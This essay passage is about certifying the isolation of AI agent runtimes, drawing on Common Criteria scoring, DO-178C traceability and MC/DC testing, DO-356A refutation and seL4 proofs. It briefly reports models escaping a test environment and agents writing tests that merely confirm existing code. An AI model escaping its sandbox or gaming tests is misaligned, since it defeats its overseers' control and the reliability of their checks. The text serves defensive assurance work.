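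An evaluator can complete EAL1 without the developer's help, but the higher levels are too demanding for many products. Common Criteria describes EAL4 as the highest level likely to be economically feasible for an existing product line. EAL7 is practical only for products with a narrow security function that suits extensive formal analysis. A full agent runtime, with its gateways, tools and frequent updates, is a poor candidate for EAL7, though a small network filter inside it might qualify.

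### Scoring an attack

An evaluator who finds a way out of the sandbox has to decide whether it disqualifies the product. Under the Common Criteria, this depends on attack potential, a measure of how much effort and skill the attack requires. The evaluator scores the attack on five factors listed in the evaluation manual and adds up the points.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, three months 10, rising to 19 for more than six months |
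| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

The product fails if a successful attack requires no more than the attack potential that the product is supposed to resist.

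| Total | Attack potential required | Levels at which the product fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | EAL1 to EAL7 |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | EAL4 to EAL7 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | EAL5 to EAL7 |
| 20–24 | High | EAL6 and EAL7 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | None |

Suppose an evaluator finds a bug in the microVM monitor that lets sandboxed code take over the host. Finding it and building a working attack takes two months (7 points) and an expert in virtualisation (6). The monitor's source code is public (0), and an attacker can rent as many sandboxes as necessary (0). The attack also needs an extensive purpose-built program, which the manual counts as specialised equipment (4). The total is 17, which rates the attack as Moderate. At EAL5 the runtime would fail until the developer fixed the bug, but at EAL4 it could receive its certificate with the bug still there.

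The open name lookups in AWS's Sandbox mode would have scored much lower. Even if a proficient attacker (3 points) had needed a month (4 points) to find and exploit them, using public information, unlimited access and standard equipment (0 points each), the total would have been 7. The product would then fail at every level, provided that the security target covered name lookups.

A vulnerability that is too hard to exploit to affect the certificate is called residual. Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro (2026), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification*, compare tolerating such a vulnerability to accepting a residual risk, but they note that the score for difficulty of exploitation ignores impact. A bug that exposes one temporary file and a bug that exposes every customer's bucket get the same score if they are equally hard to exploit. A buyer of an agent runtime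 should therefore ask what residual vulnerabilities the evaluators found. The scheme publishes the security target but not the technical report in which the evaluators record their scoring.

The scores look more exact than they are. The manual states that its values are "not mathematically proven" and lets evaluators choose intermediate ones. In its worked example, users unlock a terminal with a number of four to six digits. At the permitted rate of 60 guesses an hour, an attacker needs about 42 hours on average. The manual gives this attack a total of 1, although its table gives 2, one point for taking up to a week and one for easy access. It then rates the attack as below Basic, a category that the table doesn't have. The error doesn't matter here because the attack is so easy, but near a boundary a single point can decide whether a product passes. Malacario and colleagues, who work at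 Italy's national cybersecurity agency, call the manual's vulnerability analysis too generic, abstract and subjective.

Another weakness of the general method, particularly for software that many customers share, is that it combines the effort of discovering an attack with the effort of carrying it out. The first attacker may need an expert and two months, but after publication a second attacker may need only a copy of the program and an afternoon. For this reason, guidance on hardware security boxes from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, rates the two separately. Smartcard evaluators also use separate tables, which have different values and split the rating into phases (GlobalPlatform, 2026). An evaluation of an agent runtime would be more informative if it reported both kinds of effort, since an attacker who can influence an agent through a web page can put a published escape on that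 page.

### How AI tools change the scores

The general scoring table dates from November 2022, before AI systems could do much of an attacker's work. Such systems most directly reduce two of its factors, time and expertise. If an AI tool shortens the two months in the monitor example to two weeks, with the same bug and sandbox, the total falls from 17 to 12, and a runtime that passed at EAL4 now fails. If the tool also lets a proficient attacker do the work of an expert, the total falls to 9, and the runtime fails at every level.

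There is good evidence that both reductions are happening for software. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found that AI capabilities as of April 2026 made offensive cyber operations much more widely available than 2025 models had, even to people without special expertise. An earlier study from their institute, RAND, had found no statistically significant benefit from AI assistance. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* cites CVE-Bench, a test in which AI agents try to exploit real critical vulnerabilities. The best agents initially succeeded 13% of the time, and less than a year later OpenAI reported 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

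Poschmann (2026), in *AI is changing security testing, but not all vulnerabilities are created equal*, agrees that AI accelerates security testing but argues that hardware vulnerabilities still require specialists. Poschmann writes for a security vendor, PQShield, but the argument is plausible for attacks that require someone to open a chip and probe it. It applies less to agent runtimes, which are mostly software that an attacker can study from anywhere.

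The manual already allows evaluators to take this into account. It states that freely distributed tools can let people with little expertise carry out an attack, and that equipment or expertise can substitute for time. No certification authority appears to have published guidance on how to score an attacker who has a capable AI agent, so two laboratories could reasonably give the same escape different scores.

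An agent runtime also has a capable AI system inside it from the start, and that system may find new flaws by itself, as OpenAI's models did when they escaped their test environment. The security target should therefore assume at least an expert attacker with unlimited attempts. A developer who selects EAL2 or EAL3 should have to explain why resistance to a Basic attacker is enough.

### The Windows 2000 certificate

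According to RCPmag's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003), Microsoft announced in October 2002 that Windows 2000 had received an EAL4 certification, and then publicised it heavily. Jonathan Shapiro, who worked on operating-system security at Johns Hopkins University, argued in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* that an assurance level means nothing until the reader knows which requirements the evaluators checked. For example, a certificate showing that a program very reliably paints the screen red doesn't help a customer who needs it to paint the screen black.

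Microsoft had chosen the Controlled Access Protection Profile. A protection profile is a standard set of requirements for a class of products, here operating systems, which a developer can adopt in its security target. This one was suitable for "an assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community" and protected against inadvertent or casual attempts to breach security. It explicitly excluded determined attacks by hostile and well-funded attackers. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) pointed out that the profile covered networked use only if the entire network was under the same constraints and a single management.

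In Shapiro's blunt translation, customers should not connect the system to the internet, use e-mail on it or install software from anyone they did not completely trust. Few buyers of Windows 2000 can have planned to use it that way, so the certificate could be accurate and still irrelevant to them.

A similar assumption would defeat the purpose of certifying a sandbox, because a security target that assumes well-behaved code excludes the threat that matters most. A security target may also exclude hostile code without mentioning it, if it describes the person typing requests as a trusted user and treats the agent's code as acting for that user.

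Shapiro's criticism of the examination is less convincing. He wrote that an EAL4 evaluation "is not required to examine the software at all" and compared it to an audit that checks whether the paperwork is present but checks none of the numbers. This is wrong for EAL4 today, because the current standard requires evaluators to examine a subset of the implementation, though that subset may be small and Shapiro was writing about an earlier version. He also acknowledged that Microsoft's profile was the most complete one then available for operating systems and that commercial Unix-based systems did no better.

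Defenders of the standard have mostly replied that its critics expect too much of it. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, accepted that Shapiro had the general idea but wrote that people misunderstand and often overstate what the Common Criteria and its levels mean for a product's security. The reply is correct about the standard, and ISO/IEC now similarly advises purchasers to consider what the evaluators examined and whether it fits their needs.

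It does put a heavy burden on buyers, though, and the standard's vocabulary has not always helped them. The same Windows profile described its environment as having a "moderate" level of risk. Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, called this "grade inflation" and attributed it to a fear that people would see assurance as impossibly difficult. The terms still cause mistakes. QIMA's *Common Criteria in 2026*, an explainer from a testing company, describes the EAL4 attacker as having moderate attack potential, when the standard puts it one grade lower, at Enhanced-Basic.

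### Certified products that failed

In the Windows case, the claim was too weak for its readers. Other certified products have failed against threats that their evaluators were supposed to consider, including a device on which customers enter their card PINs. Patel recounts that attackers could defeat it by cutting a small hole in the casing and hooking a paperclip onto an internal communication line. The attack needed no exotic equipment, so its score would probably have been low enough to disqualify the device, but the evaluators had not thought of it.

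ROCA, published in 2017, was harder to foresee. It was a practical way to factor a widely used kind of RSA key, and it affected chips with high-assurance certificates, whose evaluations had included a claim of resistance to attackers with High attack potential. Minerva and TPM-Fail, discovered later, also affected products certified at high levels.

The scoring system provides a partial defence of the ROCA evaluations. If experts need more than six months to discover an attack, the general table gives 19 points for time and 6 for expertise. The total of 25 is rated Beyond High, and a product with such a vulnerability can still pass at EAL7. Chip evaluators use different tables and would not have scored ROCA this way, but their highest level also excludes some attacks. The defence is of little use to chip owners, because once the researchers had published their method, other attackers did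 not have to repeat the research.

The two failures call for different responses. An evaluation that misses a paperclip attack has fallen short of its own standard, and more imaginative testers might have caught it. With ROCA, it matters more how quickly everyone who relied on the certificates could find out and replace the affected products. An agent runtime needs both imaginative testing and a fast way to notify users and replace affected products, because a laboratory might overlook a simple route such as name lookups, and researchers might discover a new attack on the processor after the evaluation.

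Finding the products affected by a vulnerability is difficult. For *sec-certs* (2023), Janovský and colleagues built software to collect all Common Criteria certificates and their accompanying documents and match them with the US national vulnerability database. They found it arduous to assess how a vulnerability affects certified products, because the documents are unstructured and the relationships between the products are unclear. An agent runtime that builds on a separately certified virtual machine monitor or cryptographic library would have the same problem. Its developer should publish a list of components and versions, so that customers can tell whether a new vulnerability affects them.

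These cases show that a high evaluation level cannot substitute for knowing which attacks the evaluators tried, but they do not show that evaluation is worthless. Certified products attract researchers, and nobody knows how many flaws the same products would have had without an evaluation. Patel, who is generally critical, thinks a vulnerability search based on an honest component list reliably catches known flaws inherited from other software. He makes no claim about how often each kind of failure occurs, and his first-hand experience comes from one laboratory between 2019 and 2021.

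### The American and European schemes

The United States and the European Union both use the Common Criteria, but in different ways. The American scheme, run by the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), has abandoned the seven levels. It publishes protection profiles for categories of product and requires exact conformance, which means that a security target must match the profile's requirements and may include only the options the profile permits. Every product in a category must therefore meet the same requirements and pass the same prescribed tests.

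This makes products easy to compare, but it limits how hard the evaluators look for unknown flaws. According to Patel, in the vulnerability analysis for such an evaluation, they search public sources and then test for whatever flaws the search suggests, assuming an attacker with Basic attack potential. The 17-point escape in the monitor example would be well outside the scope of that analysis.

QIMA's *Mapping EUCC to Common Criteria* explains that in the European scheme, EUCC, the level of vulnerability analysis has replaced the EAL as the main criterion. The standard grades this analysis from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. A "substantial" certificate covers AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, and a "high" certificate covers AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5. According to the rules reproduced by Lexaris, the applicant must also document the product's intended use and the associated risks so that the assessors can judge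 whether the chosen level is suitable.

A European "high" certificate can be based on an AVA_VAN.3 evaluation, which requires resistance only to an Enhanced-Basic attacker, three grades below Beyond High. The 17-point escape would be a residual vulnerability under that certificate but would fail a product at AVA_VAN.4. A relying party should therefore judge the certificate by its AVA_VAN number instead of its label.

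For the storage-only claim, the European approach tests against a stronger attacker, while the American approach does not let each developer define the problem. A protection profile for agent runtimes could combine both advantages by requiring every runtime to address name lookups, metadata services and default settings, and by specifying an attacker strong enough to represent a capable model.

Jarvis points out that profiles are optional under the general standard, so a developer without a suitable one can write its own security target. This is harder in the American scheme, because evaluations there depend on a profile for the product's category. Borrowing a profile from another category can also fail. Patel describes profiles that assume a self-contained appliance, while the product, like most agent runtimes, is software that depends on a host. Rewording the security target cannot fix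 that mismatch.

Patel also doubts that the current method can handle machine-learning components, because a functional requirement is usually a list of things to check and a learned function has no such list. This is a good reason to keep the language model outside the boundary, since the storage-only claim should not depend on how the model behaves. The same problem arises if the runtime relies on another model to decide which tool calls are safe, since that model is then part of the control.

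New evaluations will increasingly use the 2022 edition. atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), a summary by a testing laboratory, gives 31 December 2026 as the last day to start an exact-conformance evaluation under the older version 3.1. According to the same summary, new evaluations can use version 3.1 profiles for one more year after that. Certificates typically last five years, so buyers will encounter both versions for some time.

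Evaluation is expensive under either scheme. Patel reports that evaluations routinely take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and Shapiro put Microsoft's spending on documentation for Windows 2000 in the millions. Before signing a contract, developers can reduce delays by running the published tests themselves and checking that they can supply evidence for everything inside the boundary. For a hosted agent runtime, the length of an evaluation may be a bigger obstacle than its price. If an evaluation of AWS's Sandbox mode had begun when BeyondTrust reported the flaw, it could have ended by certifying a configuration that customers no longer had.

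## Tracing each requirement to code and tests, as DO-178C does for aircraft software

Common Criteria evaluators at EAL4 read only a subset of the source code, so they can miss faults in the rest. Developers of aircraft software have to account for much more of their code. Most follow DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. Under DO-178C, developers are expected to link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and to link the code back to the requirements.

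*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, accepts DO-178C as one way to show that software meets the airworthiness rules. Developers may propose another way, but those who choose DO-178C must satisfy every objective that applies to their software.

### How the consequences of failure set the level

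Before anyone applies DO-178C, engineers assess how the failure of each function would affect the aircraft. The worst failure that a piece of software could cause determines its level, from A to E, and the level determines how many objectives the developer must meet. Each objective specifies a result, such as reviewed requirements, and leaves the method to the developer. Some objectives also require independence, which means that someone other than the author must check the item.

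| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries, or a crew that can no longer cope | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: a much smaller safety margin, perhaps minor injuries | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: inconvenience, such as a routine change of flight plan | 26 | 2 |
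| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but twelve more of its objectives require independence. Much of Level A's extra assurance therefore comes from having someone other than the developer check the work.

The Common Criteria instead let the developer choose the assurance level. Aviation's approach would suit an agent runtime better, because the runtime's components differ so much in importance. If the network filter fails, an attacker can take everything the sandbox can read, so the filter belongs at the top level. A library that draws charts inside the sandbox could be at Level E, since the storage-only claim must hold however badly that library behaves. A logging component outside the sandbox belongs at the same level as the filter if it can open network connections, even though its purpose is mundane.

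### A traceability table for the storage-only claim

Take version 4.2 of the runtime, the example from the security target. Part of its traceability table might look like this:

| Requirement | Design element | Code | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: Admit requests only to the customer's bucket | Destination check in the network filter | `check_destination` | Send a file to the customer's bucket and another to a stranger's | The first arrives and the filter blocks the second |
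| R2: Resolve names only through the restricted resolver | Resolver with a fixed list | `resolve_name` | Send a lookup to an outside server that the tester controls | The server receives nothing |
| R3: Refuse redirected requests | Redirect check in the network filter | `check_redirect` | Redirect a storage request to another site | The filter blocks it |
| R4: Refuse to start if a setting is unknown | Start-up check | None | None | None |
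| None | None | `debug_upload` | None | None |

R4 is an untraced requirement. The start-up check is in the design but not in the code, so a misspelt setting can still leave the sandbox open. Pirch and colleagues found similar gaps between OpenClaw's security roadmap and its code, and a table like this one would have made them obvious. If R4 had code but no test, the developer would not know whether the check worked.

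The last row, `debug_upload`, is untraced code. A programmer may have added it to collect crash reports during development and forgotten to remove it, in which case it should be deleted. It may instead serve a purpose that the requirements omit. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, explains that requirements which emerge during software design go back to the system level, where engineers consider their effect on safety. Here, someone would have to check whether the storage-only claim still holds, since whoever wrote it didn't mention this upload route. Testers working only from the list of requirements would not have tried that route.

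A complete row shows that the links exist, but the code may still be wrong. OpenClaw's audit component could have had a complete row even though it missed dangerous calls in all but one layout. Reviews and tests have to find such faults, so an evaluator should spend more time on the test column than on checking that every cell is filled.

### Four tests for one rule

Tests can pass because they never run the faulty code. Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests run. At Level A, DO-178C requires a demanding form of structural coverage called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The tests must make every condition in a decision both true and false, make the decision itself both true and false, and show that each condition can change the outcome while the others stay fixed.

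Suppose the network filter checks every request and allows it if the destination is the customer's bucket on the storage service, the name lookup uses the restricted resolver, and the request is not redirected. The filter has to decide before the lookup leaves the sandbox, because the lookup itself can leak data.

Three conditions give eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough.

| Test | Destination is the storage service | Lookup uses the restricted resolver | Redirected | Outcome |
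|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Allow |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Block |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Block |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Block |

Tests 2, 3 and 4 each differ from test 1 in a single condition, and each reverses the outcome. The four remaining combinations break the rule in at least two ways, so they add nothing to MC/DC coverage. A rule with ten conditions of this kind would need 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024. NASA's software engineering handbook recommends MC/DC where running every combination is impractical, so for a rule this short an evaluator might as well run all eight.

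The four tests catch mistakes that a weaker measure would miss. If the programmer forgets the resolver check, test 3 fails because the filter allows a request it should block. Tests 1 and 2 both pass without the check, and they would satisfy a measure that required only one allowed and one blocked request.

Developers using MC/DC must derive their tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code. Rushby points out that this serves two less obvious purposes. It ensures that the requirements are about as detailed as the code's branches, because developers can't reach full coverage otherwise. It also reveals code that no requirement leads to, which may be reachable even if it looks unreachable.

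*A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst and Veerhusen) reports a survey of the aviation software industry in which many considered MC/DC difficult and its cost exorbitant. Checking someone else's coverage claim is easier. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) is written for people who have to do this, and its five-step method works without a coverage tool. An evaluator could apply the method by hand to the few decisions on which the storage-only claim depends.

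If the lookup condition is missing only from the code, test 3 fails and someone has to investigate. Someone also has to investigate if the condition is missing only from the requirement, because nobody writes test 3 and the coverage results then show a condition in the code that never affected an outcome.

If the condition is missing from both the requirements and the code, the rule becomes "allow if the destination is the storage service AND NOT redirected." Three tests now give full MC/DC. They pass, and every remaining row of the traceability table is complete, but code in the sandbox can send the customer's files out through name lookups. Coverage shows whether the tests exercise the code, and traceability shows whether the code and the requirements match, but neither can reveal a missing requirement.

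Tracing also doesn't reveal whether a requirement is wrong. AWS's engineers could have recorded the open lookups in Sandbox mode as a requirement, traced it to the code and tested it successfully, and the advertised claim of isolation would still have been false.

### Whether the process makes software safe

Rushby concludes from incident reports and anecdotal evidence that essentially all flight software failures come from missing or mistaken requirements and none from programming errors. DO-178C seems good at making code match its requirements but less good at getting the requirements right.

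Defenders of DO-178C cite its service record. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014), a paper on the previous edition, notes that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and that nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software failure. The paper predates the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Counting only lost aircraft also leaves out other serious accidents. SIDC, a Belgian space-weather centre, describes a 2008 Qantas flight that suddenly pitched down and injured more than 100 passengers, which investigators attributed partly to a design limitation in its flight-control software.

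Even a perfect safety record would not show that the standard caused it. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway find the argument from past safety unconvincing, since careful developers might both follow the standard and write safe software for other reasons. Some participants at their workshop thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe systems without any standard. Daniels, who works in the industry, calls the record "comforting and surprising" and worries that nobody knows which parts of the process produce it. He cites an analysis of military transport aircraft software that found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B.

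Rushby suggests several other reasons for the record. Investigators study every accident, designs change slowly, and a few experienced companies work under close supervision, much of it by their own FAA-approved engineers. Agent runtimes such as the year-old OpenClaw have almost none of these advantages, so a developer who adopted all 71 objectives should not expect aviation's results.

The most direct criticism comes from *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by an expert committee of the US National Research Council. It accepts that a better process can lead to better software but finds the correlation too weak to count as evidence of dependability, because even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software. It says developers should state the properties they claim for their software and produce evidence that it has them.

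This criticism applies to some DO-178C evidence more than the rest. Minutes of a review show that a meeting took place, while the result of R2's test shows what the program did when somebody sent a lookup, and an outsider can repeat that test. Critics are right that a count of completed objectives is weak evidence about a particular filter, but those objectives also produce tests and analyses of the filter itself, which an evaluator of an agent runtime should ask for first. The Council also recognises that process evidence is needed to show that the software in the field is the software that somebody tested, since tests can't show this alone.

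Daniels proposes an experiment that could settle part of the dispute. One team would verify an existing open-source program to Level D, and a second team would take it through Levels C, B and A. Researchers could then compare the defects found with the effort spent. He suggests using OpenSSL, a cryptographic library. An open-source agent runtime would also work, and would let researchers study the question where the answer is now most uncertain.

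### Accidents and attacks

DO-178C concerns accidents, and Graydon and Holloway note that safety standards have traditionally excluded security. Defences against accidents may not stop attacks. For example, cosmic radiation occasionally flips a bit in a computer's memory at cruising altitude. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes the standard defence, in which three channels perform the same calculation and a voter discards a result that differs from the other two. This works because a particle usually hits only one channel. But if an attacker finds a request that gets past the network filter, it would get past three identical copies too.

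The formula Rushby uses to relate DO-178B's objectives to failure rates makes the difference clearer. Roughly, the probability that software fails is at most the probability that it contains a flaw, multiplied by the probability that flawed software fails. Rushby guesses that recent aircraft software fails about once in 10⁷ hours, or more often. Extensive testing of the whole aircraft plausibly keeps the second factor below 10⁻³, which leaves about 10⁻⁴ for the first. An attacker who has found the flaw can trigger it every time, so the second factor is no longer small, and years of trouble-free operation offer little reassurance about an isolation claim.

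Aviation therefore has separate security standards. DO-326A describes the process for assessing and treating security risks, and DO-356A describes the methods. According to GlobalSpec's summary of DO-356A, they cover malware, forged data and the effects of outside systems, but not physical attacks. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, accepts both standards in *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020). Under this guidance, applicants identify what needs protection and how an attacker could reach it, judge the consequences and the difficulty of an attack, and add protections until the remaining risks are acceptable.

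The second of those steps is the most useful for the storage-only claim. Listing every way data could leave the sandbox gives someone a chance to notice name lookups before anyone writes the filter's requirements. EASA also expects applicants to assess threats that nobody foresaw at certification, which would include a new attack on a processor.

DO-356A then calls for refutation, a deliberate attempt to prove the security claim wrong. Butcher (2021), in *Guidelines and Considerations Around ED-203A / DO-356A Security Refutation Objectives*, written for a British aerospace research project, contrasts this with ordinary verification. A tester verifies R3 by redirecting a request and confirming that the filter blocks it. To refute the storage-only claim, the tester tries to get data out by any route, including ones the requirements don't mention. On the runtime without a lookup condition, all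 three coverage tests would still pass, but a refuter with a server on the internet could find the leak, as BeyondTrust did in AWS's product.

The standard's three refutation objectives require developers to analyse the system for new vulnerabilities, test how exposed those vulnerabilities are, and keep a test plan whose results they have examined and whose discrepancies they can explain. They can use penetration testing, static and dynamic analysis, formal proof and fuzzing, in which a program generates many unusual inputs and checks for anomalies. Butcher recommends combining methods because each misses some flaws that another would find. He also repeats DO-356A's warning that developers have sometimes known about an ordinary bug for years before anyone realised it was exploitable. An unexplained crash in the network filter therefore deserves a fix, even if nobody can yet see how to exploit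 it.

Tools that only carry out attacks need no formal qualification under DO-356A, so an AI agent can serve as the attacker without being qualified. This is reasonable because a successful escape is convincing regardless of what produced it. A failed attempt is much harder to interpret, since the sandbox may be sound or the attacker may have been poor. Butcher wrote his guidelines partly because DO-356A does not specify how much refutation is enough. A certificate that relies on refutation should at least state who attempted the attacks, with which methods and for how long.

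Regulators have been slow to adopt all this. Blecken, Hintze and God (2024) report that European aircraft certification has required a security assessment since 2020. *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) reports that the FAA was still setting security conditions for individual aircraft types in June 2026, almost two years after proposing a general rule. EUROCAE published the successor to DO-326A in October 2024 (Goebel, *New Publication*, 2024), but *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published* (Papageorgiou, 2026) still listed the older edition as the one EASA recognises.

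### Weekly releases and AI-written code

A full DO-178C assessment of every weekly release is not feasible. Aviation Today's *DO-178C* cites a software vendor's estimate that producing the software and its evidence can take months or years and cost about $100 per line in some cases. At that rate, a 6,000-line core, about the upper limit for Nanobot's, would cost $600,000, and the developer would have released many newer versions before the work was finished.

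The traceability table takes much less work to keep up to date, at least for the components that enforce isolation. A developer can store it with the code and have the build system reject any release in which an isolation requirement lacks a passing test or a changed function lacks a requirement. The FAA's procedure for modified software also works well for agent runtimes. The developer identifies the changes, analyses what they affect, repeats the necessary verification and records the outcome. If a weekly release changes only the chat interface, the developer can keep most of the evidence for the filter.

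It is difficult to know what a change affects. On 30 October 2025, an A320 flown by JetBlue suffered an upset at 35,000 feet that left 22 people with minor injuries. Airbus found that a recent software release had made a flight-control computer vulnerable to bit flips from radiation. *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) reported that a large portion of the active fleet needed a fix. Investigators had not published a cause by May 2026, but Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, suspects that the release added a function that the other channels did not cross-check. If he is right, new code bypassed an old protection that still worked. A new tool in an agent runtime could likewise bypass the filter by opening its own connection.

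Airbus could at least name both the faulty version and the earlier one airlines should return to, and regulators ordered the change the day Airbus announced it. A runtime developer who releases weekly needs to be able to identify faulty and safe versions more often than Airbus does.

DO-178C also requires evidence for settings. Developers must either verify a configuration file together with the program or test the program for every value the file may contain. AWS's network mode has three values, so testing them all is easy. A free-form list of approved destinations has too many possible values to test, so a developer who offers one should restrict the certified configuration to a particular list.

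For AI-written code, the relevant rules are those for tools, in RTCA's companion standard DO-330. According to the software company AdaCore, the standard is meant to ensure that tools are at least as dependable as the manual work they replace. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, explains that developers must qualify a tool if they rely on it to meet an objective without verifying its output. The strictest of the five qualification levels applies to tools whose output becomes part of Level A software. A coding model is a poor candidate for any level, since its supplier may replace it within months and nobody can specify the correct output for every prompt.

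Developers can avoid the problem by verifying what the model writes. They already verify the output of compilers, which Rushby says are usually unqualified, and this is one reason DO-178C requires so much testing of the executable program. AI-written code can therefore go through the same reviews and tests as any other code.

Independence is harder to preserve when one model writes the requirement, the code and the tests, because it can omit name lookups from all three. The result will then look like the three-test example, with perfect coverage despite the omission. DO-178C defines independence in terms of people, so it does not settle whether a second copy of the same model counts as independent. For the isolation components, the cautious choice is to have a person write the requirements and someone outside the development team attempt the refutation.

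Evaluators should also ask what the tests were derived from. A coding agent told to reach full coverage can read the code and write tests that confirm whatever the code does. Those tests would reach the same coverage as tests derived from the requirements, but they would miss an absent resolver check, because none of them would check that the request fails.

Some parts of a runtime do not suit this method. The language model has no branches that correspond to requirements, so MC/DC would reveal nothing about its behaviour. The kernel inside a microVM has millions of lines that nobody wrote to meet the runtime's requirements, and tracing them afterwards would cost far more than most developers could pay. A more practical approach is to assume that an attacker controls both and apply the method to the filter, the resolver, the start-up check and the process that decides what runs in the sandbox.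 Developers also have to test these four components together. The FAA certifies only complete aircraft and engines because, as Rushby explains, many hazards arise from unexpected interactions between supposedly separate systems.

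## Proving isolation with machine-checked mathematics

A proof can cover every request that an attacker might send to a network filter, including requests that nobody has thought of, whereas tests can try only some of them. The highest Common Criteria levels require some of this mathematics. But a proof applies to a mathematical description of the filter, so an evaluator of a verified runtime mostly has to check whether that description matches the filter that customers use, which is the subject of the isolation claim.

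### From code to theorem

To verify a program, engineers need a formal model that defines mathematically what each instruction in the program does. They also write a specification of the permitted behaviour, then prove that it permits everything the model can do. In symbols, the theorem is B(M) ⊆ B(S), where B(M) is the set of the model's possible behaviours and B(S) is the set of permitted ones.

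A proof assistant, such as Isabelle/HOL, Lean or Rocq, is a program that checks each step of a proof and rejects any that does not follow. An evaluator can therefore skip the proof, which can run to hundreds of thousands of lines, but still has to read the theorem and the definitions behind it.

Integrity, one of the two properties involved in isolation, means that one sandbox cannot change another's private data. Let s be the state of the machine, s′ the state after sandbox A takes a step, and p(s) the private data of sandbox B. Integrity requires p(s′) = p(s) for every state s and every step that A can take.

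Confidentiality is harder to express, because reading a secret does not alter it. The usual solution, noninterference, compares two possible states. Let s ~ t mean that an observer cannot tell state s from state t. Confidentiality requires that if s ~ t, then s′ ~ t′, where s′ and t′ are the states that follow s and t after the same step.

Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* illustrates an information leak with two machines, each with a public and a private register. Both public registers hold 0, while one private register holds 0 and the other holds 1. An observer who sees only the public registers cannot tell the machines apart. If a program then sets the public register to 1 whenever the private one holds 1, the public registers differ, and the observer can deduce the private values.

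For the storage-only claim, the observer is everything outside the sandbox except the customer's bucket. Two sandboxes that hold different files must look the same to this observer after every step. The claim also forbids incoming data, so the same condition must hold with the sandboxed code as the observer and the outside world as the secret.

Suppose the engineers' model includes a step for opening a connection but none for looking up a domain name. They could still prove the theorem in a proof assistant, even though real code could send files out through those lookups. If they added lookups to the model as something an outsider can see, the proof would fail until the developer restricted the resolver. Trying to prove the theorem is therefore a good way to find errors in the filter's code, but it cannot reveal a route that the model omits.

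### seL4

The best-known verified isolation software is seL4, a microkernel (an operating-system kernel reduced to a few essential functions) with about 10,000 lines of verified code. According to the research group Trustworthy Systems, the original 2009 proof showed only that the kernel's C code matched its specification. The specification might still have permitted leaks, and a compiler might have introduced errors into the binary. Later theorems dealt with both problems.

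| Theorem | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | The C code does only what the specification allows | Whether the specification is secure |
| Binary correctness | The machine code behaves like the C code | Whether the processor matches its model |
| Security | The specification enforces integrity, availability and confidentiality | Whether the system's designer has set up access rights as the theorem requires |
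| Initialisation | The system starts with the access rights that its designer wrote down | Whether the designer wrote down the right ones |

The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use since 2009. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code, and in the assumptions about hardware and compilers. They also found defects in kernel configurations that the proofs do not cover.

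This is better evidence than the safety record of aircraft software because it includes a comparison. The same project produced both the verified and the unverified code, so careful developers alone cannot explain the difference. Some of the unverified code may be harder to write, since it deals directly with hardware. But an independent test of compilers also suggests that verification reduces errors. The researchers spent about six processor-years testing CompCert, a verified C compiler, and found none of the errors in its middle stages that they had found in every other compiler they tested.

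seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong. The proofs take on trust about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm, about 1,200 lines of boot code, and the management of the processor's caches. They also assume that no device misuses direct memory access, which lets hardware such as a network card write to memory without going through the processor. The confidentiality theorem excludes timing channels. This omission matters for a hosted agent runtime, where hostile code from one customer may share a processor with another customer's data.

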